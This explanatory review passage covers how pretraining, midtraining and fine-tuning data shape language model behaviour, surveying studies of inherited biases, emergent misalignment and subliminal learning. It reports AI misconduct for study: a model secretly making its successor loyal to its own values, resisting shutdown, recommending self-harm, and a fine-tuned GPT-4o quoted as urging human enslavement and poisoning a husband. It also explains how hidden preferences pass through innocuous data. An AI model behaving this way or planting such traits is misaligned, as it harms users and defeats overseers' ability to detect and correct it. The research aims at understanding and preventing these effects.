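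Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They studied 32 *cognitive biases*, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. One is the framing effect, in which someone prefers a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate. They measured each bias by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias, and scored the difference from −1 to 1.

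Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo (7 billion weights) and T5 (11 billion), on each of two datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds each. Each model normally goes with one of the datasets. The researchers then checked which of the resulting models had similar biases.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
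| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Nothing (random groups) | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the original fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50. Most of the new models kept the direction of their pretrained model's bias, whichever data they were fine-tuned on.

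The authors conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, but the table supports a weaker claim. Models from different pretraining groups were only about 12 per cent further apart than models from the same group, compared with 4 per cent for fine-tuning data, so neither grouping explains most of the differences. The pretraining groups also differ in more than data. OLMo and T5 have different architectures and sizes as well as different training text, so the experiment cannot show whether the biases came from the data or from these other differences.

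To save money, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both shortcuts could make fine-tuning look weaker than it is. The new models improved at least 85 per cent as much on a knowledge test as the original fine-tuned models had, but their average bias scores correlated with those of the original fine-tuned models at only 0.49 and 0.59. However, the same grouping appeared among 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned in full.

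### Text about AI systems

Training text also describes AI systems, often as villains. If a model learns expectations about Italians from text, it may also learn expectations about AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the worry that models trained on stories about AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend (*misaligned* AI) will behave like the AI in those stories.

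Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary text, and another from the same text with about 9 per cent of the documents replaced to remove most discussion of AI. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, which showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

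The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The researchers had written artificial documents about situations like those in the first set of questions, but none for the second set.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
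|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added stories of misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on the second set. The bad examples had a small one, perhaps because ordinary text already contains plenty of them.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made the misaligned choice in 34 per cent of the first set, and the one trained on good examples did so in 9 per cent. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct.

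Each version had only one seed, because a single run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting on them. The post-training was simple and its safety examples were mainly about misuse by users, so it was not a strong test of whether later training can undo what a model learned earlier.

### When later training wins

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) set up a harder test, in which models assigned crews to trading ships. The researchers first trained some models on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

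When the researchers tested the models on cases where the motives conflicted, the models followed the documents they had been trained on. The charter version of a model with about 110 billion weights obeyed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit version chose profit 92 per cent of the time. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had similarly found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents they were trained on first.

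Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46 per cent of the time. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

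The earlier documents determined the outcome only while the fine-tuning examples were consistent with more than one outcome, much as the seed did for the bank with two matching inputs. The ship task is artificial, and a model has read far less text about a fictional charter than about men and women. A small number of examples might not override a tendency that so much text supports.

Other kinds of post-training also have broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. This improved the models' conduct on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered. Fine-tuning on narrow data can also spread bad behaviour well beyond the subject of that data.

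These results are compatible with the finding that stereotypes barely change after pretraining. Yahia and colleagues studied general post-training, which was not designed specifically to remove the stereotypes they tested. They also measured the probability of sentences, not what an assistant says to a user. An assistant could learn to avoid a stereotype in conversation while still giving the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. They did run a question-answering test, but the smaller models tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question, so low bias scores might only reflect this.

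### What small models can show about large ones

Yahia and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion weights, and they compared seeds using models with 410 million. The leading commercial systems are much larger, and outsiders cannot retrain them with different data. Larger models also begin by learning which words occur together, so they probably acquire stereotypes early in pretraining too. The effect of later training on those stereotypes is harder to guess.

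The evidence on that question is mixed. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that the influence of pretraining grows with a model's size and the amount of data. But *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-trained models matched human behaviour slightly less well than the pretrained models they came from, and that in the Qwen family the gap widened with each generation.

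Developers have also come to rely more on reinforcement learning since Betker wrote. In this method, a model produces many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. In the ship experiment, switching to one form of it nearly erased the effect of the charter documents. Reinforcement learning also makes "the dataset" harder to define, because the model generates part of its own training data. Two runs that start with the same questions can, by chance, learn from different answers.

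## Insecure code and number lists: training data with effects their content does not show

Counting words in the training text helped predict which stereotypes a language model would favour. But two discoveries from 2025 suggest that someone who read all of a model's training data might still not foresee the rest of its behaviour. In one, training on examples of flawed computer code made a chatbot hostile on subjects unrelated to code. In the other, a model picked up a liking for owls from lists of numbers.

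### Code with undisclosed flaws

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, collected 6,000 requests for code, such as a function that copies a file, each followed by an answer with a security flaw that the example did not mention. They fine-tuned several models on these examples, including GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned GPT-4o answered a request for its philosophical thoughts with "Humans should be enslaved by AI", and advised a user who had had enough of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave answers like these 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

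The effect depended on more than the flawed code. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, although the answers stayed the same. Training on secure answers to the original requests did not produce it, and training on 500 different flawed examples had little effect. Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and these researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. Even specialists would therefore probably not have foreseen them from a description of the data.

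The effect also depended on the model. The same examples affected GPT-3.5 Turbo less often than GPT-4o, and they affected the smaller GPT-4o mini only when the researchers asked it for code.

### Why flawed answers might spread

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same fields caused no misalignment.

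The team then used a tool that breaks a network's internal numbers into about two million features, and looked for those that had become more active. The feature that most influenced misalignment seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones, and training on flawed answers strengthens the characters who would give them. That would also explain the educational control, since a helpful teacher might well write insecure code for a lesson.

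*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers a simpler explanation, which is that fine-tuning on insecure code may break the controls developers add to a text predictor to make it behave. But Betley's team found that the code-trained model refused harmful requests much more often than a model fine-tuned to stop refusing, and still gave more hostile answers to harmless questions. Wang and colleagues also produced strong misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse requests. That version had still had ordinary training as an assistant, so fine-tuning could have damaged something that training added.

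In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment by training four open models on bad medical, legal and security advice. After this training, 17 to 35 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with less than half a per cent after training on good advice. They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features behind the effect. Many were about villains, domination and manipulation.

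Fine-tuning on these documents, tidied up and paired with suitable questions, did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6 per cent, in a version of Google's Gemma 3 that also gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. New questions and answers that another AI model wrote, inspired by the same documents, raised the rate in Gemma 3 to 10.4 per cent, with far fewer incoherent answers. New pairs inspired by random documents gave 4.0 per cent. The subject of the text therefore mattered, but checking only for sinister subjects would not have shown that the new pairs would have a stronger effect than the original documents. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the stronger effect came from the question-and-answer style or from something about AI-written text.

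### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

An expert can find the flaws in insecure code, but Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pass on a preference through data with no visible connection to it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a *system prompt* (a standing instruction that precedes every conversation) telling it, for example, that it loves owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

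Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, repeated this with the open model Qwen3-VL and 100,000 number lists from each teacher. Before training, the model named a cat 8 per cent of the time when asked which animal it loved. Training on lists from a cat-loving teacher raised this to 42 per cent, and training on lists from a teacher instructed to *hate* cats raised it to 39 per cent, so someone who knew the teacher's instructions could still have predicted the wrong effect. This did not happen with every preference. Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite 65 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students of a teacher that hated it.

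Cloud's team had looked for the hidden preference by asking other AI models to judge the data, and by having a model read the lists in its prompt instead of training on them. Neither method revealed it, according to Hadley and Gultepe (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. Hadley and Gultepe also found evidence against meaningful links between animals and numbers, such as a cat lover writing more nines because of cats' nine lives. They added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and student. This should have weakened any meaningful link, but the preference shifted 1.9 times as much as without the noise in one model and 1.3 times as much in another. The link between an animal and certain numbers seems to be largely an accident of a particular model's weights.

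Skills can spread in this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in a text, then collected its answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions, removing any that mentioned counting or spelling. A student model trained on these answers improved from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent correct at counting letters, and a version with a different fine-tuning set-up reached 59.8 per cent. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6 per cent. Nothing in the subject matter of the two sets of answers showed which one would improve counting.

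The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised a model's preference for wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent, but the figure was only 12.9 per cent when they tested the same model without the system prompt used in training. The effect also vanished when they trained all the model's weights instead of only the small set that LoRA adds. Their title is too strong, though, because other researchers have since produced the effect in a small model while training all its weights.

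### Why a shared starting point matters

In Cloud's experiments, a preference passed between copies of the same model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why. Suppose its preference for owls is $3a + b$, its answer to a question about numbers is $a + 2b$, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves each weight in proportion to its effect on that preference, say to $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$. This also shifts the teacher's answer to the number question from 0 to 0.5.

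The student also starts at 0 and learns only to copy the answer of 0.5. One small training step moves each weight in proportion to its effect on that answer, say to $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.10$. The student's liking for owls is now 0.25, although its training never involved owls.

The liking rises whatever the multipliers in the number question, as long as the teacher's answer to it changed at all. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in the teacher's weights, $J$ the effect of each weight on the number answers, and $\eta$ the size of the student's step. For small changes, the teacher's answers shift by $J\Delta_T$, and the student's first step towards them is

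$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. The teacher moved in the direction that increased its preference for owls fastest, and any step partly in that direction also increases the student's preference for them.

This works only if each weight has the same effect in both models. If the student's liking for owls were $3a - 2b$, the same step would lower it by 0.05. In a real network, the effect of each weight depends on all the others, so training on the same lists usually changes models with different weights in different ways.

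The guarantee covers only the first of the many steps in real training. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to longer training in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, where a helpful component of this kind remains but other terms can work against it. They tested it on networks that recognise handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to copy teacher outputs unrelated to digits. It still became better than chance at recognising digits if it had started from the same weights as the teacher.

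For language models, a shared start between teacher and student greatly helps a preference pass from one to the other, but it is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students on number lists, using small models whose pretraining differed in known ways. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group, whose lists came from a teacher without the preference.

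| Student's pretraining compared with the teacher's | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even models that began pretraining with identical weights passed on much less to each other if they had seen their data in different orders. The advantage of a close match between teacher and student mostly disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities instead of its finished text. Companies increasingly use this method to train one model from another.

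Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These kept between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models, and between 5 and 36 per cent in another. A reader with a computer could detect the unusual frequencies, but could not tell whether they stood for a dog or an elephant, because what they stand for depends on the model.

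### Tracing an output to its training examples

Researchers have also worked in the other direction, starting from something a model does and looking for the examples responsible. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computing power, since it requires a new training run for every example. *Influence functions*, a method from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

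$$L(z';\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z';\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $z$, $z'$ | the training example to remove, and the output to explain |
| $\hat\theta$, $\hat\theta_{-z}$ | the model's weights after training with and without $z$ |
| $L$ | the loss, which is high for an output the model finds unlikely |
| $\nabla L$ | how the loss responds to a small change in each weight |
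| $H$ | how sharply the average loss over all $n$ examples curves, and so how firmly the data hold the weights in place |

Suppose a model has a single weight, which it predicts for everyone, and its loss is half the squared error. If 100 training examples average 50, training sets the weight to 50. If one of those examples is 150, the product of the last two factors, divided by $n$, gives an estimated change of (50 − 150)/100 = −1 when that example is removed, which lowers the weight to 49. Retraining on the other 99 examples would set it to their average, 48.99. Multiplying the estimated change in the weight by $\nabla L(z')$ gives the effect on the output.

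The estimate is this good because the loss forms a simple bowl and training reaches the bottom, neither of which is true of large networks. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that the effect of removing one example is highly sensitive to randomness in retraining, so a new random seed can change it. Estimates for single examples can also miss the effect of a group. If fifty web pages state the same fact, removing any one changes almost nothing, but removing all fifty may remove the fact from the model.

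To apply the method to large models, researchers simplify $H$, compress the gradients or add up each example's effect during training. Others train many models on random parts of the data and use the differences between them to estimate each example's effect. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a common test of whether the scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets.

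Tracing works fairly well for facts that a few documents state. In one test, *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false statements in the training data, for instance by changing Italy to Canada. It removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each subject and retrained the model. The model repeated the falsehoods less often after removals based on tracing than after removals based on simpler methods.

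Influence scores have a weaker record for broader behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores for language models only weakly matched the effects of removing training examples or giving them more weight. Newer methods try to avoid the difficult parts of the calculation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes two copies of a model, trains one to make a given output more likely and the other to make it less likely, and looks for the training examples whose loss differs most between the two.

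Hadley and Gultepe point out that, in subliminal learning, even a perfect method of tracing behaviour to training data could link a model's preference for owls to the right lists of numbers without explaining what the numbers had to do with owls.

### Using the model to read the data

A more promising approach is to have the model interpret the data before training. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looked for the system prompt that made a set of number lists most probable. They first adjusted a string of numbers that stood in for the prompt, then asked the model to put those numbers into words and kept the wording that best fitted the lists. The resulting prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method of the same type succeeded in 17, and seven methods that searched for the words in other ways never succeeded.

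The lists therefore contain the preference in a form that the right model can decode. But the method also identified the animal from lists that had no effect on the student, so it can show that data carry a trait but not that training will pass the trait on.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the effect itself. They averaged a model's internal response to the training examples, added this average to its internal state while it answered questions, and recorded what it preferred. The examples appeared unrelated to the preferences they carried, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything in them. The results for one model, Qwen3-14B, were mixed:

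| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method detected three of the four preferences, badly underestimated one of those, and predicted a rise where there was a collapse. The researchers tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result. A developer making a real forecast could not select the best result this way.

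People also do poorly at this task. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader would not expect. It found 6,575 such datasets, covering eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers predicted the side effect correctly in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A leading AI model was right 86 per cent of the time. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary data, because the program selected datasets partly for having effects that were hard to predict. But they suggest that unaided reading is a poor safeguard and that AI readers already provide a better one.

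In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that shaping AI systems through their data requires a theory of how patterns in the data produce structure inside the model. One reason they give is underspecification, which they say arises because networks can compute the same answers in different ways. This is a position paper, and the theory does not yet exist. But later experiments with number lists support the point about underspecification, since the same lists can change one model and leave another unchanged.

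### How much this matters for ordinary training

The laboratory conditions were extreme. Every example in the number experiments came from a teacher model with the same fixation, whereas companies usually mix data from many sources. In the OpenAI experiments, the amount of misalignment depended on the share of wrong answers, and text written by people caused broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. Training on just 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In most of the controls, such as those with secure code or correct advice, the data had only the effects a reader would expect.

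Ordinary training has nevertheless produced such an effect at least once. Ye and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a set of business-skills examples made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Developers also commonly train models on text from other models. The two models often descend from the same original, and hidden preferences pass most easily between models that do. Filtering the text for bad content would not stop these preferences from passing. A developer would do better to record which model wrote each example and under what instructions, and to train a model on a sample and test it before using the rest.
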